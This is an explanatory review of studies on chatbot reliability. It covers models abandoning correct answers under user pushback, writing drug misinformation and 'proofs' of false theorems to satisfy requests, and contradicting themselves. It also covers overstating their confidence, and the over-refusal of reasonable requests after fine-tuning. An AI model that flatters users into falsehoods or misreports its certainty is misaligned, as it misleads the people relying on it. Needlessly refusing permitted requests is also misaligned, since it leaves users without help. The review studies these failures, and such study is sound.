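When the researchers erased the direction that the classifier relied on, none of the 25 answers improved. They conclude that a classifier can detect information that has no effect on what the model writes. That may be true, but this test is weak evidence for it. They erased the direction only in the later layers, where the classifier's accuracy had already dropped to about 61%. Removing a signal that a premise is false would also be unlikely to help a model correct the premise.

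### Disagreeing with a right answer

The UNESCO and University College London researchers tested pushback, a user's disagreement with an answer the model has just given, on 15 models that had answered climate questions correctly. Global Issues reports that the researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, then presented fabricated evidence. Every model gave in, and some even agreed that climate change is mainly due to something other than carbon dioxide. Das and Heath both report that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

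News reports differ on what the most widely repeated figure, "eight in ten", refers to. According to Global Issues and Das, about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. Kitson writes that 15 models were tested and "eight out of 10 changed their responses", which reads as a share of the models. Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, told UN News that a model can reverse its answer in "eight out of 10 of these cases", which a listener could easily take as a share of all challenged answers.

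This last reading can't be right, because accuracy fell too little. Suppose the models started with 90% of their answers correct, the figure Kitson gives for neutral questions. If users could overturn eight in ten of those, accuracy would fall by about 72 points. It fell by 31 to 35 points, which means that 34% to 39% of the correct answers had changed by the end. If eight in ten of those changed at the first disagreement, disagreement alone overturned about 30% of correct answers. That is still a serious problem for anyone using a chatbot to check facts, but most of the correct answers didn't change.

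On the same assumptions, claimed expertise and fabricated evidence together overturned only about one in ten of the answers that had survived the first challenge. This is partly a selection effect, because the first challenge had already overturned the least secure answers. Still, it suggests that the models reacted more to the disagreement than to the reasons given for it. Giving way to a convincing fake study is understandable when a model can't check whether the study exists, but a bare "I don't think that's right" contains no argument.

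A University of Arizona study tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in longer conversations. When a user kept repeating false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. *Study* (2026), the university's press release about the research paper in *Scientific Reports*, gives few numbers.

All seven models did worse on obscure topics. The researchers infer that more training data on a topic makes a model harder to mislead about it, which seems likely. If so, users can most easily talk a model out of a correct answer on subjects where they are least able to notice the error. But a model may not have learned the answer on an obscure topic, and then giving in to the user isn't a case of knowing that a claim is false and failing to say so.

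Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it, then accepted it again in the same conversation, which the researchers call "reverberation". Marvin Slepian, the senior author, warns that a decision based on such a model could depend on when someone asked. Pressure may not be the only cause, since a model that samples its words can also change its verdict by chance when asked again.

The press release calls DeepSeek-R1 the most persuadable of the seven models, mostly because it tended to answer argumentative prompts with sarcasm that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret. That is closer to a failed measurement than a finding about persuasion. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance, but a model that changed its answer whenever anyone questioned it would do the same.

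### Writing about a difference that doesn't exist

Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen, so the only truthful response to a request to explain why one is safer than the other is that they are the same drug. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave language models requests like this about 50 drugs in *When helpfulness backfires*. Their earlier work had shown that all five models they tested could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly.

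GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the misinformation 50 times out of 50, and Llama3-8B did so 47 times. Only Llama3-70B refused many of the requests, turning down 21. This is one of the clearest examples of the gap, because the researchers knew that the models had the relevant fact and the request directly contradicted it.

Adding two sentences to the prompt made a large difference. One gave the model permission to refuse, and the other reminded it to recall the relevant facts first. With both sentences added, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. Llama3-8B refused 33 times but didn't give the right reason, so it was apparently responding to the permission to refuse without using what it knew about the drugs. But a patient who doesn't know that the names are equivalent wouldn't think to add such a reminder.

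The researchers also fine-tuned two of the models on 300 examples of refusing illogical requests. On new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and 79% of its answers gave the right reason. Refusals also rose on requests about writers, singers and places, so the training generalized beyond drugs.

But the retrained models also refused some reasonable requests. Of the 20 that the researchers tried, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. A tool that turns down a quarter or more of reasonable requests would greatly annoy its users, though Chen and colleagues say that training did not lead to over-rejection. The true rates are uncertain with only 20 requests, but part of the improvement came from the models becoming more willing to refuse any request.

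All five models are now old, and newer ones have done well on a related but easier test. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected all eleven well-known vaccine myths, including when the prompt came from a "convinced believer". Medical experts rated the answers as accurate, but the replies to believers, who most need to understand them, were harder to read. Fact-checkers have rebutted these myths thousands of times, and the users stated them openly, so the test doesn't show how the same models would handle a less familiar falsehood contained in a request.

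### Proving false theorems

In a harder version of the same test, a user asks a model to prove a false mathematical statement. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used a language model to turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false theorems. One original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is false. After a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the results, 501 problems remained.

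GPT-5 produced a "proof" of the false theorem 28.5% of the time, the lowest rate among eleven models. Gemini 3 Pro did so 33.1% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.1%.

Much of this is ordinary failure at mathematics. On the 318 problems that required a proof, the researchers separated those where a model had solved the original problem from those where it hadn't:

| Model | False proofs, original solved | False proofs, original not solved |
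|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 55% |
| Grok-4 | 41% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57% | 71% |

The middle column is the better guide to the gap between knowing that a claim is false and saying so, because it covers problems whose original version the model had solved. Even there, the model may have written some of the false proofs without knowing that the claim was false, since solving a problem doesn't guarantee that it will see why an altered version is false.

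To show that the models were following the user rather than making mistakes, the researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the negation of each false theorem. These negations were true, and the model tried to prove them 97.7% of the time. The researchers call this clear evidence of sycophancy. It shows that the instruction determined which side the model argued, but a model with no idea which side was true would do the same. The researchers could have asked a neutral question, "Is this theorem true or false?", to find out which theorems Qwen3-4B could recognise as false, and then checked how often it "proved" those.

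Another experiment raises doubts about whether "sycophancy" is the right word. The researchers edited the conversation so that the false theorem seemed to be the model's own suggestion, then asked for a proof. GPT-5 did about as well as before, but the weaker models produced false proofs even more often, by up to 15.6 percentage points. No user had said the theorem was true, so sycophancy can't fully explain the false proofs. These models seem to accept what is already in the conversation, whoever put it there.

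Models made fewer errors when told to check the statement before trying to prove it. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by 34 points, which suggests it was already able to catch many of its errors. Further training helped less, lowering Qwen3-4B's error rate only from 55.5% to 50.9%.

The newest models do much better on a similar test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, which asks models to try to prove research claims that recent papers have refuted, including conjectures that mathematicians had taken seriously. GPT-6 Astra gave 168 answers in the August edition and never claimed a proof. It identified the statement as false in 77 answers and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91.

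That is a big improvement on earlier models, which regularly claimed such proofs when the test began in March 2026. The result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 28.5%, because the theorems are different and "try to prove" leaves more room to admit failure than "prove". In the 91 answers, GPT-6 Astra may not have known that the statement was false, but it didn't claim to have proved it. That is just as useful to a mathematician who would otherwise have had to find the error in the proof.

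A model that is better at mathematics isn't automatically more honest in this way. Gemini 4 Argon got 83% on the same group's October test of research questions with definite answers, but only 39.8% on that month's false claims, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%. An answer earns three points for saying that the claim is false, two for admitting failure or openly changing the claim, one for quietly changing it, and none for claiming a proof. A program that always said "I can't prove this" would get 66.7%. Gemini's score means that at least 40% of its answers either quietly changed the claim or claimed to prove it.

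### Why a model would go along with a falsehood

The usual explanation is that people train chatbots to agree with users. Post-training rewards the replies that raters prefer. If a user asks how to take amoxicillin for flu, a rater who also believes that amoxicillin treats flu will prefer a clear schedule to a reply saying that the drug won't work. Enough ratings like that will teach a chatbot to agree with false claims even when it would state the facts correctly if asked.

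*Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as partly helpfulness taken to an extreme, because assuming the user is right makes an answer look more helpful. Petrov and colleagues also cite Sharma and co-authors, who traced sycophancy to human ratings that favoured persuasive but untruthful responses.

Agreeableness was a poor explanation for ChatGPT's readiness to call business hypotheses true, but it is more convincing here, because a user who says "that's wrong" or asks for a leaflet has revealed what answer would please them.

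Pretraining probably also contributes. In textbooks, an exercise that begins "Prove that" nearly always states something true, and most questions have true premises. A model that learned this pattern would write a proof or give a number of days even if it had no tendency to flatter. This would explain why the weaker models accepted theorems that seemed to be their own, which a tendency to flatter users does not easily explain.

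Running the same prompts on a model before and after post-training would help separate the two explanations. Davide and Collovà blame Minerva's post-training, which relied mainly on English examples and ratings, but acknowledge that they haven't tested the version from before post-training. Chen and colleagues' success with 300 examples shows that training can narrow the gap without supplying the missing facts, but it doesn't show that training created the gap.

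### What a fair test of pushback needs

A model that never changed its answer would pass the UNESCO and University College London experiment perfectly, but it would be very frustrating to use, because models make mistakes and users often notice them. A user's objection is evidence that the answer may be wrong, and how much it should count depends on who is objecting.

Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of its answers right, and its users object to 60% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they will object to 60 wrong ones and 45 right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was right is 45 out of 105, or 43%, so the model should reconsider. If users object to right and wrong answers equally often, as someone who rejects climate science altogether might, the chance stays at 90% and the objection is no evidence that the answer was wrong.

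The model usually can't tell which kind of user it has, so it should check the answer again, change it if the check or the user's argument reveals a real error, and otherwise keep it and explain why. To test whether a model does this, researchers have to challenge both wrong and right answers, with the same words and the same persistence. The UNESCO and University College London experiment, as Global Issues describes it, challenged correct answers.

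The mix of answers matters too. These four imaginary models respond to pushback on questions with two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right:

| Model | Right answers it changes | Wrong answers it changes | Final accuracy if 90% started right | Final accuracy if 50% started right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Always yields | 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
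| Yields at random | 35% | 35% | 62% | 50% |
| Yields mostly when wrong | 10% | 80% | 89% | 85% |

When nearly all the answers start out right, the stubborn model beats the one that listens, because few of its answers need correcting. When half start out right, the last model is clearly the best and the other three are equally useless. Training chatbots to do well on a test where every answer starts out right would probably make them stubborn.

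A fair test should also include conversations in which the user repeats the question without disagreeing. Some answers change by chance on a second attempt, and researchers need to subtract those changes before attributing the rest to pushback.

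## Self-contradiction, and whether a repeated answer is more likely to be right

A chatbot can reverse its verdict on a scientific claim without being challenged. The user may only have repeated the question, changed a few words or asked again a few days later. Such contradictions are easier to spot than errors, because a marketing manager doesn't need to know the right answer to see that "true" and "false" can't both be right. Cicek and colleagues therefore advise managers to repeat important questions and compare the answers. This helps more if the chatbot's wrong answers are also the ones most likely to change.

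### Four ways to get opposite answers

| What changes | First answer | Contradictory answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Emotional advertising increases purchase intent: "true" | The identical prompt: "false" |
| The wording | The same claim: "true" | People are more inclined to buy after seeing an emotional advertisement: "false" |
| The claim becomes its negation | The same claim: "true" | Emotional advertising does not increase purchase intent: "true" |
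| The day | The same claim on Monday: "true" | The identical prompt on Thursday: "false" |

Some differences between a chatbot's answers are harmless. Two replies can give the same verdict in different words, and the chatbot may be right to change its answer after a large new study comes out.

Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so chance alone can produce every contradiction in the table. A researcher who gets a different answer after rewording a question therefore needs to know how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same.

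### Why identical prompts get different answers

Language models give varying replies to the same question mainly because they sample their words at random. But commercial services still give varying replies at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round the rest, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a very large number of additions for every token.

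The order varies with the number of requests. A server handles many users' prompts together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. The manager's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that the order varies because many processor cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. Its reason is that the operations that produce a model's output normally don't depend on which core finishes first.

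The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This fix slows generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

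Queens is part of New York City, so the replies didn't contradict each other at that point. Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied. If "true" leads "false" by 70% to 30%, rounding won't reverse a verdict the model gives in its first word.

Small numerical differences are more likely to change the answer of a model that reasons first, because a near-tie between possible next tokens anywhere in its reasoning can change all the text after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and finds that the outputs differ. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem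 within about 100 tokens, and accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, which is only two or three of its 30 problems.

### Ten repetitions of 719 hypotheses

Cicek and colleagues put each business hypothesis to ChatGPT ten times and counted how many verdicts matched the original study:

| Verdicts on a hypothesis | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
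| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Unanimous, right or wrong | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Contradictory | 19.8% | 13.2% |

ChatGPT was consistent on 86.8% of the hypotheses, and both consistent and right on 73%. People often mistakenly report the 73% as its consistency rate, probably because of Washington State University's press release, which says that ChatGPT was inconsistent and then that it "consistently estimated only 73% of the statements accurately". The article can cause the same confusion because it counts every hypothesis with at least one wrong answer as a sign of inconsistency, although GPT-5 mini was perfectly consistent on about half of those.

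The 13.2% also depends on the number of repetitions. A chatbot with a 97% chance of answering "true" each time has a 26% chance of contradicting itself over ten attempts, but only a 6% chance over two. Based on the published figures, two people who each asked GPT-5 mini once about the same hypothesis would have got opposite answers between 3% and 7% of the time.

The article doesn't say whether each repetition began a new conversation. If not, ChatGPT had its earlier verdicts in context, which might have led it to repeat or change them. In 2024, accuracy differed between the ten repetitions by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.002), which is odd if each one began a new conversation. The differences were small, though, with accuracy always between 75% and 78%.

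### What a unanimous verdict is worth

Cicek and colleagues don't report how often unanimous verdicts were right, but simple arithmetic on their figures for GPT-5 mini gives the answer:

Unanimous verdicts that were right = 72.9 / 86.8 = 84%

Answers on contradictory hypotheses that were right = (80.0 − 72.9) / 13.2 = 54%

The second calculation starts from the overall accuracy of 80% and excludes the hypotheses that GPT-5 mini got right every time. Because the published accuracy is rounded, the result could be anywhere from 50% to 58%. The same two calculations for GPT-3.5 give 83% and 52%.

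So asking repeatedly is informative mostly when the answers disagree. A manager who asks once gets an answer with an 80% chance of being right. If she asks ten times and the answers conflict, any one of them has little more than a 50% chance of being right. If all ten agree, the chance that they are right rises only to 84%.

Unanimous errors were also slightly more common than contradictions, at 13.9% of hypotheses compared with 13.2%. They accounted for about 70% of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, and repeating the question ten times did not reveal them. A majority vote would hardly have helped either. GPT-5 mini was right three times or fewer on 17.9% of the hypotheses, so a vote could have been right on at most 82.1%.

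This pattern shows that ChatGPT's errors are not random slips. GPT-5 mini was consistently right about most hypotheses and wrong about a smaller group. It got 72.9% of the hypotheses right all ten times. If it had had an 80% chance of being right on every attempt at every hypothesis, it would have got only 11% right all ten times.

Even GPT-5 mini's 84% accuracy on the hypotheses where it was unanimous is at most 4.5 percentage points higher than a program would score by always answering "true". Such a program is also unanimous every time, and it would score at least 76.1% on the full set of hypotheses. It would score at least 79.5% on those where GPT-5 mini was unanimous, because GPT-5 mini could beat it there only by correctly answering "false". GPT-5 mini recognised so few unsupported hypotheses that it can have done this unanimously for at most 3.9% of the full set.

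The newer model contradicted itself less. The share of hypotheses to which ChatGPT gave contradictory answers fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share it got right all ten times rose by the same amount, so the share it got wrong all ten times did not grow. However, a developer can make answers more consistent just by lowering the temperature, and the article doesn't give the temperature for either year.

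Cicek and colleagues suggest making repeated prompting a standard part of quality assurance in finance, healthcare and energy. This takes little effort and would catch some unstable answers, but a company that treated ten matching answers as verification would miss most of the errors.

### The same question on different days

Someone who repeats a question a few days later gets a new random draw, and other things may have changed too. Web search may return different pages, or the company may have replaced the model or edited its hidden instructions. Even routine maintenance can change an answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that new processors, drivers and software libraries can alter the low-level arithmetic. In its example, a model completes "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with "eggs" or "butter" depending on tiny differences. The user usually can't tell which of these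 changed the answer.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The topics included voter ID and asylum support. One of the five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

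Despite the title, Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model did not give a coherent answer. Outdated information was a recurring weakness, with chatbots sometimes presenting an old policy or figure as current. A chatbot can repeat the same outdated answer every day for ten weeks without contradicting itself. When a policy or figure changes, a good chatbot should change its answer, so a fair test has to keep its reference answers up to date.

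The test used only 22 questions, mostly about British civic life. But daily testing of the products people use detects changes that a one-time laboratory test would miss, and the method would be easy to extend to scientific claims.

### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on mathematics problems, obscure facts and TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that can lead people to repeat common misconceptions. A language model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed any that changed its meaning. People who inspected about 1,250 of the pairs agreed that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning, depending on the dataset. The models answered without random sampling.

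Rewording changed average accuracy by only 0 to 5 percentage points in most cases. GPT-4.1, for example, got 76.3% of the original TruthfulQA questions right and averaged 73.7% across all the wordings. But for 21% of the questions, its answers to different wordings received different grades. Gains on some questions offset losses on others. Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, had exactly the same accuracy on the original questions as on a majority vote across wordings, yet its original answer and the majority vote disagreed on 23% of the questions.

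These figures only approximate rates of self-contradiction. Answers to factual questions were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so a model that answered one wording and declined another counted as inconsistent, while one that gave two different wrong answers did not. Some of the GPT models' answers might also have changed without any rewording, because the outputs of commercial services vary even without sampling.

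Faghih and colleagues argue that a model that answers at least one wording of a question correctly probably has the knowledge but doesn't always retrieve it. That is plausible for some questions, but five guesses are also more likely than one to include a right answer. The results of their proposed remedy, having the model paraphrase the question before answering, show how hard it is to tell retrieved knowledge from lucky guesses. GPT-3.5's correct answers to obscure questions rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence of knowledge that the original wording failed to bring out, because its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong ones.

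All 13 models are now old. Within the Qwen3 family, consistency improved with size and with step-by-step reasoning, so current models are probably more consistent.

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a study of claims from scientific papers, found fewer problems. The researchers showed 11 open models a claim with a table or figure and asked whether the evidence supported it. Each claim appeared once with genuine evidence and once with evidence altered to contradict it. The researchers then had another language model correct the claim's grammar, make it more persuasive or give it a more cautious tone. They ran every version ten times at a temperature of 1.

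Rewriting changed the majority verdict in less than 15% of cases for most models and styles. The models usually gave the same verdict in nearly all ten runs, so a shift of 3 to 5 percentage points in the probability of "supported" rarely moved it past 50%. Wu and colleagues expect rewriting to matter more for claims where a model's verdicts are more evenly split.

Cautious wording made all 11 models more likely to answer "supported", even when the evidence contradicted the claim. InternVL3-38B, for example, went from calling 52% of contradicted claims "supported" to 61%. This is partly reasonable, since "about 46.6% of participants" is harder to refute than "46.6%". But the shift remained after the researchers removed rewrites that hedged numbers or comparisons, which may be because vague claims sound safer to agree with.

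The smallest InternVL3 model shows that a model can be stable without being accurate. It answered "supported" 84% of the time when the evidence supported the claim and 81% of the time when the evidence contradicted it. Rewriting barely changed its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy. Yet it judged both versions of a claim correctly only 4% of the time, compared with 61% for the best models.

Rewording a prompt may also change which task a model performs. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tests ten models with 18 verbs for introducing a claim. Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on both true and false claims. Presumably, some models had been judging whether a claim was true when the question was about what the text said.

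### Adding the word "not"

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) states how a claim and its negation are related when the possible answers are true, false and unknown. If the claim is true, its negation is false; if the claim is false, its negation is true; and if one is unknown, so is the other. Models can break this rule when asked about the two separately. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of LLaMA-2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

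One cause of self-contradiction is response bias. A chatbot that answered "true" to 90% of claims and 90% of their negations would contradict itself on at least 80% of the claims. A chatbot that tends to answer "no" can also contradict itself, by rejecting both a claim and its negation. The effect of negation also varies between models. In Braun's legal tasks, negated prompts raised Gemma 2 27B's false negatives by 114% but lowered GPT-4o's by 23%.

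Cicek and colleagues do not describe testing negated hypotheses. Such a test would be informative, because GPT-5 mini might have accepted many hypotheses and their negations. But it might have rejected the negations, since a claim like "emotional advertising does not increase purchase intent" doesn't look much like a typical journal hypothesis.

A model can also overlook the "not" in a question. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built a test of 105,048 examples from existing questions about facts, logic and images. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", producing questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a good answer. When a model had answered the original question correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated one.

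The eight models did so in 37% to 71% of these cases. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40% of the time, so the problem isn't confined to old or tiny models. Answering "Madrid" to both questions is a contradiction, but a program that checked only whether the answers matched would count it as consistent.

A helpful assistant might reasonably take the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a typing error, because people rarely ask that. But ignoring the "not" would be dangerous if a doctor asked which of several drugs is not safe in pregnancy.

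The open models repeated an original answer more often when they had given it a higher probability. This is surprising, because knowing the right answer well might be expected to make it easier to exclude. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal activity of four open models. When negation worked, it weakened the parts of the model that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened parts that favour other answers of the same type, such as "Paris". If "Madrid" already had strong enough support, the model could still give that answer despite the weakening.

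The researchers tested this account by removing the average effect of negation from the activity of Gemma 3 12B. This restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where the model had handled the negation correctly. Models may therefore handle "not" worst in questions about well-known facts, the ones they state most reliably.

### Easy questions that models usually get right

Small rates of inconsistency add up when someone needs many right answers in a row. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) measured this by testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

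The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores between 80.5% and 92.4%. All five solved every family at least once when they had several chances, so they evidently could do these tasks but didn't do them every time. The least reliable of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between its best-case and consistent scores.

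Some of the drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The test also exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because every family started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which has little to do with judging a written hypothesis.

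But these results are the most recent here, and Kelly and colleagues make a good case for reporting consistent success alongside average accuracy. A user who relies on a chatbot for 50 easy judgements a day will get at least one wrong answer on most days, even if each judgement has a 97% chance of being right.

### Whether a chatbot that contradicts itself has a view

People often conclude from contradictions that a chatbot has no view at all on the question. Written out, the argument is:

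1. ChatGPT gives incompatible answers when asked repeatedly whether a claim is true.
2. Anything that has a view on a claim gives compatible answers about it, unless it learns something new in between.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT has no view on the claim.

Premise 1 is true of 13.2% of the hypotheses in the 2025 test, so the argument can apply only to those. Premise 2 is the weak point. A model that gives "true" a probability of 60% and "false" 40% leans towards "true", and if that lean reflects what it has learned about advertising, the model holds a weak view. Sampling makes such a model contradict itself. With greedy decoding, it would satisfy premise 2 without any change in its view.

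Unlike a chatbot, an economist who thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, and has to pick one answer, will pick "true" every time. This is a difference in how they choose their answers, and it doesn't show that only the economist has a view.

The harder objection is that a 60:40 split might have nothing to do with advertising. It could come from a general tendency to answer "true". Asking about the negation helps to separate the two. Let p be the probability that the model calls the claim true and q the probability that it calls the negation true. If the tendency adds the same amount to both, then

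view = (p + 1 − q) / 2

tendency to answer "true" = (p + q − 1) / 2

These invented examples show how different the same kind of lean can be:

| Calls the claim true | Calls the negation true | View: chance the claim is true | Tendency to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | None |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 70% | 60% | 30 points |

The model in the first row often contradicts itself but still leans slightly toward one side of the claim. The model in the second row answers the original question in exactly the same proportions but leans toward neither side. The model in the third row looks confident about the claim, mostly because it tends to answer "true". The method would fail on a model that overlooked the "not", so the opposite claim is better worded without it, for example as "emotional advertising leaves purchase intent unchanged or lowers it".

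A weak view should also be right more often than chance, and a stronger view more often still. GPT-5 mini's answers on the contradictory hypotheses were right about 54% of the time, so any views it had there were little more accurate than guessing. Cicek and colleagues could check whether the majority answer was right more often in nine-to-one splits than in six-to-four splits. If so, the splits would contain information that a single "true" or "false" leaves out.

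Critics can still object that a person with a weak view would say so, while a chatbot may write "Research consistently shows" whether it judges a claim true or false. This is a serious fault in how the chatbot expresses its view, but a chatbot could have it without ever contradicting itself.

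## What a model's stated confidence is worth

A marketing manager who has just read "True. Research consistently shows that emotional advertising increases purchase intent" can ask the chatbot how sure it is. Suppose it replies "95% sure". That is one of three figures that could count as the model's confidence, and for a single claim they might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Measure | How to get it | Result |
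|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Read the probability the model gives "true" | 65% |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | "95% sure" |
| Agreement | Ask ten times in fresh conversations | 7 of 10 answers are "true" |

Seven "true" answers out of ten are consistent with a 65% probability of "true" if the model begins each answer with its verdict and the temperature is 1, because each repetition is then a random draw with that probability. A lower temperature would usually make more of the ten answers match.

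The probability a model assigns to its answer is less useful when the model reasons first. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", that text biases the probability it assigns to C. Repeating the question produces new reasoning each time, so how often the answers agree can still reveal uncertainty that the final probability doesn't show.

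For an answer of several tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

p(answer) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(T)

Here p(t) is the probability of token t given everything before it. Ten tokens at 90% each have a combined probability of 35%, so researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. This brings the figure back to 90% and makes long and short answers comparable.

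The stated 95% is generated text, and such figures follow the human habit of rounding. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the percentages that chat models stated were multiples of five. Users still have to rely on these statements because they see only the text and not the probabilities behind it, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

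### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, says it is 80% sure every time, and gets eight right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the two errors. Someone with time to check two answers might as well pick them at random, and would find 0.4 errors on average.

Finding the errors requires a different ability, giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% means that confidence ranks answers no better than chance, and 100% means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

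Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 70% to 80%, and compare confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score instead takes each answer separately:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p(i) − y(i))²

Here p(i) is the confidence in answer i, and y(i) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures. Three imaginary models that each get eight answers out of ten right show how the measures differ:

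| Confidence in the eight right answers | Confidence in the two wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | Ranking (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 99% | 85% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 100% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.004 | 100% |

The model in the second row is badly overconfident about its errors, yet a user who knew this pattern would check the two answers at 85% and find both mistakes. Its ECE is far worse than the first model's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its average accuracy, as the first model does. The Brier score is harder to game because it also rewards confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones.

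### Before and after a task

Real chatbots show both mismatches. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with free chatbots on five tasks between 2023 and 2025. When ChatGPT-3.5 predicted American football games, its predicted accuracy was 67% and its actual accuracy was 66%. But its ranking score was 55%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so it resembled the imaginary model that always gives 80% confidence.

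Gemini 1.5 Flash had the opposite problem in a drawing game. On average, it identified fewer than one of 20 sketches but afterwards estimated that it had identified 14. Its confidence was still somewhat higher for the few sketches it got right, with a ranking score of about 74%, similar to people's 79%.

For the drawing game and a trivia quiz, Cash and colleagues asked for an estimate of the total score both before and after the task:

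| Task | Participant | Right | Expected before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
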